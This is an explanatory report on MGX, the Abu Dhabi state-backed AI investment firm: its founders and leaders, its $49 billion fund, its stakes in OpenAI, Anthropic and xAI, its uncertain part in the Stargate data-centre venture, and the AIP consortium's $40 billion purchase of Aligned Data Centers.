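# MGX in AI infrastructure: Stargate, the BlackRock partnership and Aligned Data Centers

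## MGX: who owns it and where its money comes from

MGX is an investment company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the emirate that holds most of the federation's oil. It invests in artificial intelligence (AI) at every level, from chips to finished products. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, the emirate's leading AI company, founded it in March 2024. By late 2026 MGX owned shares in three rival AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. With partners, it had also bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company that runs data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Few investors are so close to a foreign government while holding stakes in both AI developers and the data centers they need, which raises the question of how much influence Abu Dhabi's money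 gives it over Western AI.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and their power and cooling equipment. Companies state the size of data centres in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Equity is money that buys a share of ownership. Debt is money that the borrower must repay even if the business does badly. Enterprise value is the value of a whole business including its debt, so the buyer of a company with an enterprise value of $10 billion and debts of $4 billion pays only about $6 billion for the shares.

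### Founders, owners and leadership

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council set up the firm in March 2024, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025).

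MGX's founders, Mubadala and G42, already knew the business. Mubadala had invested heavily in the American chip designer AMD and in 2009 created GlobalFoundries, one of the world's bigger chip manufacturers. It had also built up Khazna, a data-centre company, with G42, as Trends MENA noted when MGX launched. G42 took investment from Microsoft in April 2024, a month after MGX's launch, and by the start of 2025 had also signed deals with OpenAI and with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, though its past ties to China had worried some American politicians. Mubadala is much the larger founder, with assets of $385 billion according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026).

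Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan has chaired MGX from the start. He is the UAE's national security adviser, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president. He also oversees the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), another of the emirate's sovereign funds. The funds and companies he oversees, including G42, totaled about $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX helps bankroll Trump’s US$100 bil AI plan* (2025). MGX's vice-chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, heads Mubadala, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sits on MGX's board.

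The chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, also came from Mubadala, where he ran direct investments, the arm that buys stakes in companies. He was earlier a partner at the consultancy McKinsey. His Abu Dhabi Investment Council biography, *Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi*, also lists the chairmanship of GlobalFoundries and a directorship at Mubadala Capital. MGX and its founders have so many people in common that it would be hard to treat their interests as separate.

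MGX's exact ownership is unclear. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) describes a private investment firm with Mubadala and G42 as partners, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it "state-owned". The most detailed account is second-hand and comes from a poor source, Ithildin, an anonymous website prone to conspiracy theories. Its *MGX Fund Management Limited* summarises a form that MGX filed with American regulators in July 2025. According to that summary, MGX's management company is owned through two chains of holding companies, one leading through Mubadala to the government of Abu Dhabi and the other to G42. This is consistent with what the two founders, Mubadala and G42, announced, but the website's percentages contradict one another and don't establish how ownership is split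 between them. "State-backed" is a safer description than "state-owned", since a government fund owns part of MGX and G42 has taken private money.

Abu Dhabi rearranged some of its state funds in 2026, but MGX seems to have been unaffected. L'Imad, a newer fund, took over ADQ, an older one, according to The Circuit's *L’Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*. Sheikh Tahnoon was still MGX's chairman in May 2026 and Ahmed Yahia was still its chief executive, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Press reports that summer named the same two founders for MGX.

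### The first fund

In an ordinary sovereign wealth fund, the government supplies the money, bears the losses and keeps the gains. MGX also invests state wealth, but it manages money for outsiders too, much as a private-equity firm does. Dina calls this a reversal for an emirate that has long sent its oil wealth abroad and now raises outside capital to invest alongside its own.

The vehicle for this is MGX Fund I. The public register of Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's financial centre, lists it in an entry titled *MGX Fund ILP* as a private limited partnership for qualified investors, established on 8 May 2024. In this type of partnership, the investors, or limited partners, promise a sum at the outset, and the manager calls for it in portions as it finds things to buy. Limited partners share in the profits but do not normally vote on what the manager buys.

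In early July 2026 MGX announced that the fund had raised $49 billion, $4 billion more than its target, and had already invested in 14 companies. *MGX raises $49 billion as it scales up AI investment ambitions* (Reddy, 2026) gives the fund's remit as semiconductors, AI infrastructure and AI technology itself. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the 14 companies include OpenAI, the rocket company SpaceX, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, TikTok, Vantage Data Centers in North America, and Khazna. The Khazna investment is a little awkward because it gives the fund's outside investors a stake in a company that the fund's own sponsors built.

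The $49 billion is the amount investors have promised, and neither MGX's announcement nor the coverage of it shows how much they have paid in or how much MGX has spent. Official figures do not always distinguish between these amounts. ADGM claimed in September 2026 that its financial centre was home to more than $100 billion of AI capital, about half of which was MGX's fund. Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, pointed out that ADGM's release described this money as deployed in one part and held in another, although money still waiting in a fund to be invested has not bought any chips or buildings.

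MGX has also said little about who the investors are. Its statement mentions institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Dina, following a Bloomberg report, lists regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and large institutions. Neither account names the investors or gives their shares. The regional sovereign wealth funds might well include Abu Dhabi's own, so part of what the press has called outside money could come from elsewhere in the same government. Abu Dhabi's share of the $49 billion is not public.

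This gap matters less than it seems for judging Abu Dhabi's influence, because the manager of a limited partnership chooses the investments, and Abu Dhabi's people run the manager. Even if the emirate had supplied only a tenth of the fund, it would still direct all of it. A large outside share would increase its reach by letting it direct purchases far bigger than its own money could cover. The outside investors' one hold over MGX is that they can decline to back a second fund if the first does badly or embarrasses them.

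The fund is only part of MGX's plan to reach more than $100 billion in assets under management. That measure normally counts the current value of holdings, so rising share prices would bring MGX closer to its target without new money. Its chief investment officer, Ali Osman, has spoken of investing as much as $10 billion a year, according to The Circuit's *MGX’s $10B AI bet + PIF gaming shuffle*. At that pace, $49 billion would last about five years.

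### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

AI developers raise money in rounds, in which a group of investors buys new shares at an agreed price. The headline figure for a round is the total they invest, and the valuation is what the whole company would be worth at that share price. MGX's own contribution is a separate figure and is often undisclosed. For instance, when MGX joined the private-equity firm Silver Lake in buying 51% of the chip business Altera in 2025, the group paid about $3.3 billion, but MGX's contribution was not disclosed at the time, as The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX among top investors in new U.S. TikTok* noted. Even the best-known figure for an MGX investment, about $7 billion for the Stargate data-centre venture, began as a press report on which MGX declined to comment.

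MGX has backed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, more often than any other developer. It took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in 2024, which valued the company at $157 billion. In 2025 it made an "additional major investment" at a $300 billion valuation, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025), which did not give the amount. By February 2026 MGX's board was reviewing a fourth follow-on investment, and by May a fifth, in a $122 billion round that MGX co-led. Co-leading a round usually means helping to set its terms and investing one of the larger sums, but it does not show how much MGX invested.

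Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at first refused money from the Gulf on national-security and moral grounds, then changed its mind. MGX already held some Anthropic shares when it co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. It also joined the next round, of $65 billion, announced about three months later at a valuation of $965 billion. MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares closed that day at $97.17, and at that price MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (cited in Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, 2026).

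An unrealised gain is the difference between what shares would fetch and what they cost. MGX receives the money only when it sells, and until then the gain moves with the share price. The size of the stake can't be calculated from the gain alone, because MGX did not say what it had paid. If it had paid on average a fifth of the closing price, its shares would have cost $5 billion and been worth $25 billion. If it had paid half, they would have cost $20 billion and been worth $40 billion. The stake was certainly worth more than $20 billion that evening. According to a Chinese report, 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), the stake made MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, not counting the founders and strategic shareholders.

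MGX's stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has since changed form. MGX joined a $6 billion round in December 2024 and a $20 billion round in January 2026. These dates come from *MGX* in Data Center Observer, a small volunteer database. xAI then merged with SpaceX, which has since gone public, and MGX's board now reviews an investment in SpaceX. Again, the sources don't give the amounts MGX invested. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, was more open about its part in the $20 billion round. Fortune (2026) reports that it invested $3 billion and that its xAI holding later became SpaceX shares.

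The headline figures for these funding rounds are far larger than MGX's own spending. The two OpenAI rounds whose size is given above, the two Anthropic rounds and the two xAI rounds total about $250 billion, five times the size of Fund I. If MGX had invested $10 billion in every year of its existence, all of it in these three companies, it would have supplied roughly a tenth of that total. Its true share is probably smaller, since it has also paid for data centres, chip businesses and much else. Its board has recently reviewed investments in Databricks, whose software helps businesses build AI applications on their own data, and in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google's sister company DeepMind.

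MGX backs three direct competitors, which might look like a conflict of interest. According to Semafor's summary of a Bloomberg profile, MGX's investment chief has answered that OpenAI is strong with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. That division is a little too neat, since all three companies sell general-purpose models. A simpler reason to hold all three is that MGX doesn't have to guess which will win.

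Whichever of them wins will need a lot of compute. Semafor reports that Anthropic alone was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on it by mid-2026, and MGX said the $65 billion round would help pay for more. SpaceX earns growing revenue by leasing out computing capacity. MGX therefore has money in both companies that buy compute and companies that supply it.

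## MGX's part in the Stargate venture

The Stargate venture would have made MGX, which already backed OpenAI, a part-owner of the data centres OpenAI relied on. President Donald Trump announced the venture at the White House on 21 January 2025 alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Larry Ellison, the founder of the software and cloud company Oracle; and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Son told the audience that MGX would also be involved, as Gerut reported in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (2025).

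OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American infrastructure for OpenAI, and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Its initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations, and Masayoshi Son became chairman. Oracle was also a technology partner, so MGX was the only one of the four with no role beyond funding. The partners were still working to "finalize definitive agreements", so the announced figures were intentions.

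An equity partner in a venture like this supplies cash, usually in instalments as building goes on, and receives a share of the company. The company borrows more, builds the data centres and charges the customer for using them. It pays its running costs first, then its lenders, and its owners last, so the owners take the first losses and keep whatever is left if the business does well. A big enough stake normally brings a vote or a board seat, but the announcement gave no such terms for MGX.

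### The reported funding

The best-known figures come from remarks that Altman made to colleagues the day after the launch. The Information reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion and that OpenAI would in effect hold 40% of the venture, which implied another 40% for SoftBank. Data Center Dynamics, citing the same report, added that Oracle and MGX were expected to invest a combined $7 billion.

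Those sums make $45 billion of equity. The venture needed another $55 billion to reach its first $100 billion, and none of the later $400 billion had been raised. The partners expected to borrow much of the remaining money. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?*, SoftBank would raise the debt, and the later $400 billion would come from lenders, existing investors and new ones. Borrowing that much increases the owners' risk. If the venture built $100 billion of data centres with $45 billion of equity, a 10% fall in their value would cost the owners 22% of their money and the lenders nothing.

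Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, immediately said that the partners did not have the money. His doubt was reasonable, although he had an obvious interest in raising it. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that OpenAI had raised only about $20 billion in total, and some of that was cloud credit, which it could not have spent on buildings.

MGX's own share is less certain because later accounts divide the $7 billion differently. An article on Magzter, a digital newsstand, cites The Information for the claim that MGX alone planned to contribute about $7 billion. Other accounts have Oracle and MGX contributing $7 billion each. Altman's 40% figure allows a rough check. If $19 billion bought 40% of the venture, total equity was $47.5 billion, which leaves $9.5 billion for everyone except OpenAI and SoftBank. A combined $7 billion is $2.5 billion below that and $14 billion is $4.5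 billion above it, so $7 billion each looks like a misreading. Altman was probably rounding, though, so the check can't rule out $7 billion from MGX and a smaller sum from Oracle.

The reporting supports only the claim that MGX was expected to contribute part of about $7 billion. If it had split that amount evenly with Oracle, its share would have been $3.5 billion, just under 8% of the $45 billion. Even the whole $7 billion would have been less than 16%, far below either lead partner's share.

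### From joint venture to umbrella term

In June 2025 Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors on an earnings call that Stargate had not formed yet, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stargate AI megaproject falters*. Oracle was one of the venture's four funders, so Catz was in a position to know. If the company had not formed, MGX could not yet have invested in it.

The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the venture had not completed a single data-centre deal and that OpenAI and SoftBank disagreed about the terms of their partnership. The group was also scaling back its near-term goals, as Gil noted in *OpenAI and Softbank's $500 Billion Data Center Project Is Already Stumbling*. Its new aim for 2025 was one small data centre in Ohio. The dispute was partly over land, as OpenAI was reluctant to build on sites linked to SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, according to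 Wccftech's *The Half A Trillion Dollar Stargate AI Venture Is Now Falling Victim*. The companies also disagreed over the Stargate name, because SoftBank held the trademark but OpenAI was using it for Texas projects that did not involve SoftBank.

OpenAI meanwhile secured computing capacity outside the venture. It agreed to pay more than $30 billion a year for capacity in data centres around the country, and it made a smaller deal with CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. Together these deals covered almost as much capacity as the partners had first pledged for Stargate, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*.

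The Information later attributed much of this to a dispute over who would control the data centres. According to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, OpenAI had wanted to own them, but lenders would not finance projects worth billions for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. OpenAI then returned to its partners but dealt with each separately. At the end of July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced 4.5 GW of capacity across several American sites, under terms that split the cost of delays and overruns between them. OpenAI later promised to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years.

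OpenAI and SoftBank both wanted control of a 1 GW campus in Milam County, Texas, and settled only after a marathon meeting at SoftBank's Tokyo headquarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. SoftBank got ownership and development of the site, while OpenAI got control of the design and a long lease. MGX does not appear in these accounts of the dispute as a party or a mediator. Its absence would be normal whether it had agreed to stay in the background or had never formally joined the venture.

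In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new sites. Oracle would develop three of them, in Shackelford County, Texas, Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and Wisconsin. SoftBank would develop one in Lordstown, Ohio, and SB Energy would develop the Milam County campus. Together with the first site in Abilene, Texas, and some projects with CoreWeave, these brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years, according to the OECD's *The Stargate Project* (2026). Nearly all of that capacity was still to be built. SoftBank's own release attributed the January launch announcement to OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, omitting MGX.

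In February 2026 The Information, citing three people involved, reported that more than a year after its launch the joint venture had hired no staff and was not actively developing any data centres. Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives* gives the same account of the report. Construction, including in Texas, was going ahead under contracts between OpenAI and one partner at a time, none of which needed the company announced at the White House. OpenAI had hoped to secure 10 GW through Oracle and SoftBank by the end of 2025, and when it could not, it turned to Amazon, Google and others.

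The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favour of large separate deals. OpenAI now preferred to rent capacity from others, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. It had paused a British Stargate project, and Microsoft had taken over a Norwegian lease meant for OpenAI. OpenAI replied that Stargate is an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

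OpenAI now uses the name Stargate as an umbrella term, but the January 2025 announcement described a company with a chairman and four shareholders. An 8% stake is possible only in a company of that kind. The change did little harm to Oracle and SoftBank, which signed their own contracts in place of their roles in the venture. There is no sign that MGX received a similar contract for the American sites.

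### Who owns and pays for the sites

Abilene is the furthest along, and by April 2026 it was running on Oracle's cloud. Its owners appear to be Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Blue Owl, an investment firm. According to press reports quoted by Siegler, a technology blogger, JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion for the project and the two owners put in about $5 billion in cash. Siegler points out that Crusoe and Blue Owl raised their share from others, so there may be investors whom the reports do not name.

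The Shackelford County site, about 20 kilometres away, has a different ownership arrangement. Vantage Data Centers is developing the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, the research group Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $53 billion and estimates that the computers will eventually draw 1.4 GW. No part of the site was switched on in July 2026.

SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, owns the Milam County site. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026, according to 3DTested's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, an article on a minor website. That $1 billion, which went into an existing developer, is the clearest case of the two lead partners putting equity into the same American project.

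*How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, from Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter hostile to the AI boom, claims that Oracle and its financial backers fund every Stargate site. This is too sweeping, given SoftBank's ownership at Milam County, but Oracle has borne much of the cost and has borrowed heavily to supply the computing that OpenAI has promised to buy.

### Whether MGX funds Stargate

Some outlets still treat MGX as a backer of Stargate's entire building programme. UAE Preferred's *MGX-backed Stargate announces 6 new US sites*, for example, relies on the January 2025 announcement to link the fund to a programme worth more than $450 billion.

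No company announcement or press report on the venture documents a payment by MGX. The closest is an Axios report from the week of the launch, which said Oracle and MGX had "contributed" to the first $100 billion but gave no amount or date. Axios probably meant that they had promised money, since the partners had not finished their agreements at the time and Catz said five months later that the venture had yet to form.

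In October 2025 MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia, told The National (2025) that the company had in effect five platforms for AI infrastructure: Vantage, Aligned, Khazna, the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and a partnership vehicle that could invest in any of them or in something new. He did not list the American Stargate venture, which also suggests that MGX did not have a $7 billion holding in it. Yahia also said that "Stargate is an initiative – it's not a company", but he was discussing Stargate UAE, a separate project in Abu Dhabi, and may not have been referring to the American venture.

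Private investors don't have to announce their payments, so a lack of press reports doesn't prove that MGX paid nothing. The partners' filings with securities regulators would be better evidence. OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing on 8 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, 2026), but it did so confidentially, so regulators can read the draft before the public does. A public prospectus normally describes a company's joint ventures and its dealings with large shareholders, so OpenAI's should show whether the Stargate company ever had any money and who provided it.

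MGX is connected to the American sites through its minority stake in Vantage, a developer that The Information called central to OpenAI's Stargate project. Besides the Shackelford County campus, Vantage is building one called Lighthouse at Port Washington, Wisconsin, according to a company release on Business Wire, and Where's Your Ed At counts Port Washington among the Stargate sites. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund ADIA was also already an investor in Vantage when it helped lead a $1.6 billion investment in the company's Asian business in 2025, according to GIC's *Vantage Data Centers secures $1.6B investment in APAC platform* (2025).

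The evidence shows only that MGX promised to help fund the Stargate company and that it part-owns Vantage, a developer building at least one of the sites that now carry the Stargate name. The size of MGX's stake in Vantage is not public. Its share of Vantage's Shackelford County campus may also differ from its share of Vantage, because developers often place each campus in a separate company with its own lenders and investors. Oracle owns the chips at that campus, and chips are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre.

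MGX's shares in OpenAI are an even looser connection to Stargate. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI was in talks with the two firms in October 2026 about a new $30 billion round. OpenAI may spend some of MGX's investment on computing at Stargate sites, just as it may spend revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions there.

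## The AI Infrastructure Partnership and the purchase of Aligned Data Centers

In September 2024, four months before the Stargate launch, MGX formed an investment partnership with Microsoft, BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an infrastructure investor that BlackRock was about to take over. The partnership is now called the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP). In July 2026, AIP, MGX and GIP completed the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, a data centre developer in Dallas, Texas.

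### AIP's members and its money

BlackRock (2024) announced the partnership on 17 September 2024 under a longer name, the Global AI Infrastructure Investment Partnership. It would invest in new and expanded data centres and their power supplies, mainly in the United States, with the rest in "U.S. partner countries". BlackRock, GIP and MGX joined as investors, and Microsoft promised funding and expertise. Other companies would have full access on a "non-exclusive basis", which suggests that Microsoft got no first claim on what the partnership built.

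Nvidia at first offered only technical advice. It and xAI became members in March 2025, when the partnership took its present name, as BlackRock (2025) announced. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment such as turbines, and the American electricity company NextEra Energy agreed to help with energy but did not join as investors. The network-equipment maker Cisco had become a technology partner by June.

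That month the Kuwait Investment Authority, Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, became the first anchor investor from outside the founding group, according to BlackRock (2025). An anchor investor commits a large sum early, which encourages others to follow. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, had become the second by October. Including MGX, AIP then had three state-backed investors. None of the announcements includes how much any of them promised.

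MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia, is also AIP's vice-chairman. He told The National that GIP brings experience of running infrastructure, BlackRock brings capital on a huge scale, and MGX brings an "end-to-end view" of AI (Essaid, *MGX, AIP and BlackRock's GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres*, 2025). He said Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia bring technology and "offtake", meaning that they will use some of the capacity themselves. Offtake helps data centre owners borrow, because lenders are more willing to finance a building that already has a tenant. The arrangement could also make MGX both a landlord to xAI and an investor in it.

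Nvidia's status in the partnership has changed. The June 2025 announcement named BlackRock, GIP, MGX and Microsoft as founders and Nvidia as a technology partner. By October the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, which advised the buyers of Aligned, was listing Nvidia as a fifth founder in *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners*. Temasek's lawyers, Ropes & Gray (2026), did the same. The partners seem to have given Nvidia the title of founder later, possibly for putting in more money, but they have not explained it.

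AIP aims to raise $30 billion of equity, which it hopes will support up to $100 billion of investment. The other $70 billion would be debt, which lenders would normally secure on the data centres and their future rents. At that ratio, a 10% fall in the value of the data centres would cost the investors a third of their equity, compared with 22% at the Stargate venture's reported mix of equity and debt.

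The $30 billion and the $100 billion are both goals. Ropes & Gray said AIP held its initial closing, when a fund's first investors make binding commitments, in October 2025, but did not say how much they committed. When the partners completed the Aligned purchase nine months later, they described it as AIP's first investment and a step towards the $30 billion.

### The Aligned deal

Macquarie Asset Management, part of the Australian financial group Macquarie, first invested in Aligned in April 2018, when the company had two data centres and 85 megawatts (MW) of capacity. On 15 October 2025 AIP, MGX and GIP agreed to buy all of Aligned's equity from Macquarie's infrastructure funds and their co-investors, at an enterprise value of about $40 billion. They expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2026, subject to regulatory approval.

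The buyers completed the purchase on 21 July 2026, three weeks after the expected closing period ended, and gave no reason for the delay. On the same day they committed another $5 billion to Aligned's expansion, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026). The acquisition was the largest of a data-centre company on record (Dina, *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal*, 2026).

The $40 billion figure includes Aligned's debts, so the buyers paid less than that for the shares. They did not disclose the size of the debts. If debt made up 70% of the total, the mix that AIP aims for, the shares would have cost about $12 billion. Aligned has borrowed $1.18 billion through a securitisation, which it repays from the income of a pool of assets. MGX's payment is even harder to estimate, because the buyers have not said how they divided the cost.

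The payment for the shares went to Macquarie and the other sellers, so it did not itself add any computing capacity. The further $5 billion is meant to fund new capacity. Yahia had said in October 2025 that the buyers might put $5 billion to $10 billion of new equity into expansion over five years, so the sum committed at closing is at the bottom of that range. If all of it is equity and Aligned borrows at AIP's target ratio of debt to equity, it would support nearly $17 billion of construction.

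Abu Dhabi had a stake in Aligned before the deal. Mubadala, one of MGX's two founders, became a minority partner in August 2023, while funds managed by Macquarie held the majority, according to Aligned Data Centers (2023). The size of Mubadala's stake is not public. Because the new buyers acquired 100% of the equity, Mubadala presumably sold its shares along with Macquarie's other co-investors. If so, Abu Dhabi was on both sides of the sale, with Mubadala selling and MGX buying. Mubadala could also have reinvested its proceeds in Aligned through MGX or AIP, but neither the buyers nor Macquarie mentioned this.

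The deal therefore increased Abu Dhabi's existing stake in Aligned and seems to have made it a more senior owner. Mubadala was a junior partner to Macquarie, while MGX was one of three named buyers and may now be the largest owner.

### What Aligned builds and rents out

Aligned designs, builds and runs data centres, which it rents out. It either rents space in a building to one or more customers and supplies the power and cooling (colocation), or builds a whole data centre to one customer's specifications (build-to-suit). It holds more than 50 patents on cooling technology, which matters more for AI chips because they run hotter than the chips in ordinary servers.

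Most of Aligned's customers are hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Yahia told The National that all of them rent from Aligned and that they make up more than 80% of its business. If he was right, Microsoft, a member of the partnership that bought Aligned, is also one of its tenants. The law firm Milbank (2026) says the customers also include ordinary businesses and neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

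In this kind of business the tenant normally owns the chips, as Oracle does at the Shackelford County campus. Aligned's owners have therefore bought land, buildings, power connections, cooling equipment and the right to collect rent, but probably not many of the processors that train and run AI models. The terms of Aligned's leases are not public, but two other deals from 2026 give an idea of the terms large tenants agree to.

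In November 2026 Amazon agreed to sell a Blackstone property trust a 75% stake in 13 new data centres and rent them all back for up to 32 years, according to Rojas in *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion* (2026). These are "powered shells", buildings with an electricity supply that the tenant fits out with its own equipment. Pascus reported in *Blackstone, Amazon Web Services Sign $5B Data Center Deal* (2026) that the leases are triple-net, which means Amazon will pay property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent.

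Meta, the owner of Facebook, negotiated a more flexible lease. BlackRock's funds will own 80% of a 1 GW data centre in El Paso, Texas, and Meta will own the other 20%, according to *AI 인프라 경쟁⋯메타, 블랙록과 20조원 규모 AI 데이터센터 구축* (정, 2026). Meta plans to rent the whole site and can extend the lease four years at a time, up to a total of 20 years. Its landlord can't be sure of rent beyond the current four-year term, while Amazon's landlord could have a tenant into the 2050s. Aligned's leases with its own hyperscale tenants may resemble either case.

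### How much capacity is running

At the closing, Aligned had 51 campuses with more than 6.4 GW of operational and planned capacity. Most are in the United States, including in Northern Virginia, Chicago, Dallas and Phoenix. The rest are in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico and belong to ODATA, a Latin American company that Aligned had acquired by 2023.

The average is about 125 MW per campus, less than a tenth of the 1.4 GW that Epoch AI expects the computers at Shackelford County to draw. If Aligned builds the whole portfolio, its capacity would be close to the nearly 7 GW that OpenAI and its partners had planned for their Stargate sites as of September 2025. Yahia said Aligned could build "gigawatt-type sites", so a few campuses may be much larger than the average and many smaller.

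Neither the buyers nor Macquarie Asset Management (2026) said how much of the 6.4 GW was running. Some of it is certainly still only planned. When the parties signed the deal in October 2025, Aligned had 50 campuses and more than 5 GW of capacity, including assets under development (Milbank, 2025). Nine months later it had one more campus and about 1.4 GW more capacity. A developer could hardly have built that much in the time, so most of the increase probably came from new plans for land it already had. The enterprise value stayed at about $40 billion.

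The price also suggests that a large part of the 6.4 GW, quite possibly more than half, had not been built when the deal closed. The $40 billion price works out to about $6 million per megawatt. Meta and BlackRock expect to spend about $14 billion on their 1 GW site in El Paso, or $14 million per megawatt, and at that cost $40 billion would build less than 3 GW. This comparison can't give a reliable figure for running capacity, because Aligned's older data centres were probably cheaper to build and buyers also pay for land and power rights.

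At the same cost, Aligned could add about 1.2 GW if the $5 billion and the matching debt paid for nearly $17 billion of construction. That would be a large expansion for one company, but later investors and lenders would still need to fund much of the planned capacity.

### Who controls AIP and Aligned

MGX invested in Aligned both through its stake in AIP, one of the buyers, and by buying shares in its own name. The buyers' statements list MGX separately from AIP, and Skadden's *MGX and Consortium Close Acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026) shows that MGX had its own lawyers for the purchase. BlackRock is also connected to Aligned in two ways through its GIP business, which helped found AIP and bought shares alongside it.

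To use invented figures, suppose AIP held 50% of Aligned, MGX 30% and GIP 20%, and MGX had supplied a quarter of AIP's money. MGX would own 30% of Aligned directly and another 12.5% through AIP, so it would receive 42.5% of the profits. It would not necessarily decide how AIP used its 50% stake, because that would depend on AIP's internal rules.

The real split is undisclosed, and press accounts differ on who led the deal. Bloomberg's *BlackRock's GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) describes a group of investors led by GIP, with MGX investing alongside. Dina reports that BlackRock and MGX led it together. The Information reports that MGX led the purchase and would be Aligned's biggest shareholder, though it cites only one person familiar with the sale for the shareholding claim.

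These accounts can be reconciled. GIP could have run the negotiations while MGX put in the largest single sum, and BlackRock's money could be spread over several funds that each hold less than MGX. The Information's report is plausible, since MGX invested by both routes, but it doesn't show that MGX can outvote the others, because the largest shareholder in a group like this may own well under half of the company.

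It is also unclear who controls AIP. The claim that MGX shares control with BlackRock probably comes from The Information's article, and the partners neither confirm nor deny it in their announcements. Yahia's post as vice-chairman gives MGX a senior place in the partnership. However, the closing statement lists the same press contact for AIP, BlackRock and GIP but a different one for MGX. This suggests that BlackRock's side may handle AIP's daily business, but it doesn't show how voting power is divided.

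Kuwait may also have a separate interest. Milbank advised Wren House, the Kuwait Investment Authority's infrastructure arm, on the purchase. Wren House may have bought a direct stake, or it may only have been overseeing Kuwait's investment in AIP.

Neither the buyers' statement nor *Consórcio conclui compra da Aligned Data Centers por US$ 40 bilhões* (2026), from the Brazilian trade outlet TeleSíntese, describes how the owners divide control. A merger filing could clarify some of this, because competition authorities usually want to know who will control a company after a sale. Brazil is a promising place to look for one, since the purchase gave ODATA's data centres there new owners.

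Andrew Schaap remains chief executive of Aligned with the existing management team, and the headquarters stays in Dallas. The buyers also promised to maintain Aligned's "operational independence", which normally covers matters such as running the sites and serving customers. Owners can grant this and still choose the board, approve large investments or replace the chief executive. The buyers did not say how long the promise would last or how anyone could enforce it.

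### The search for sites in Asia

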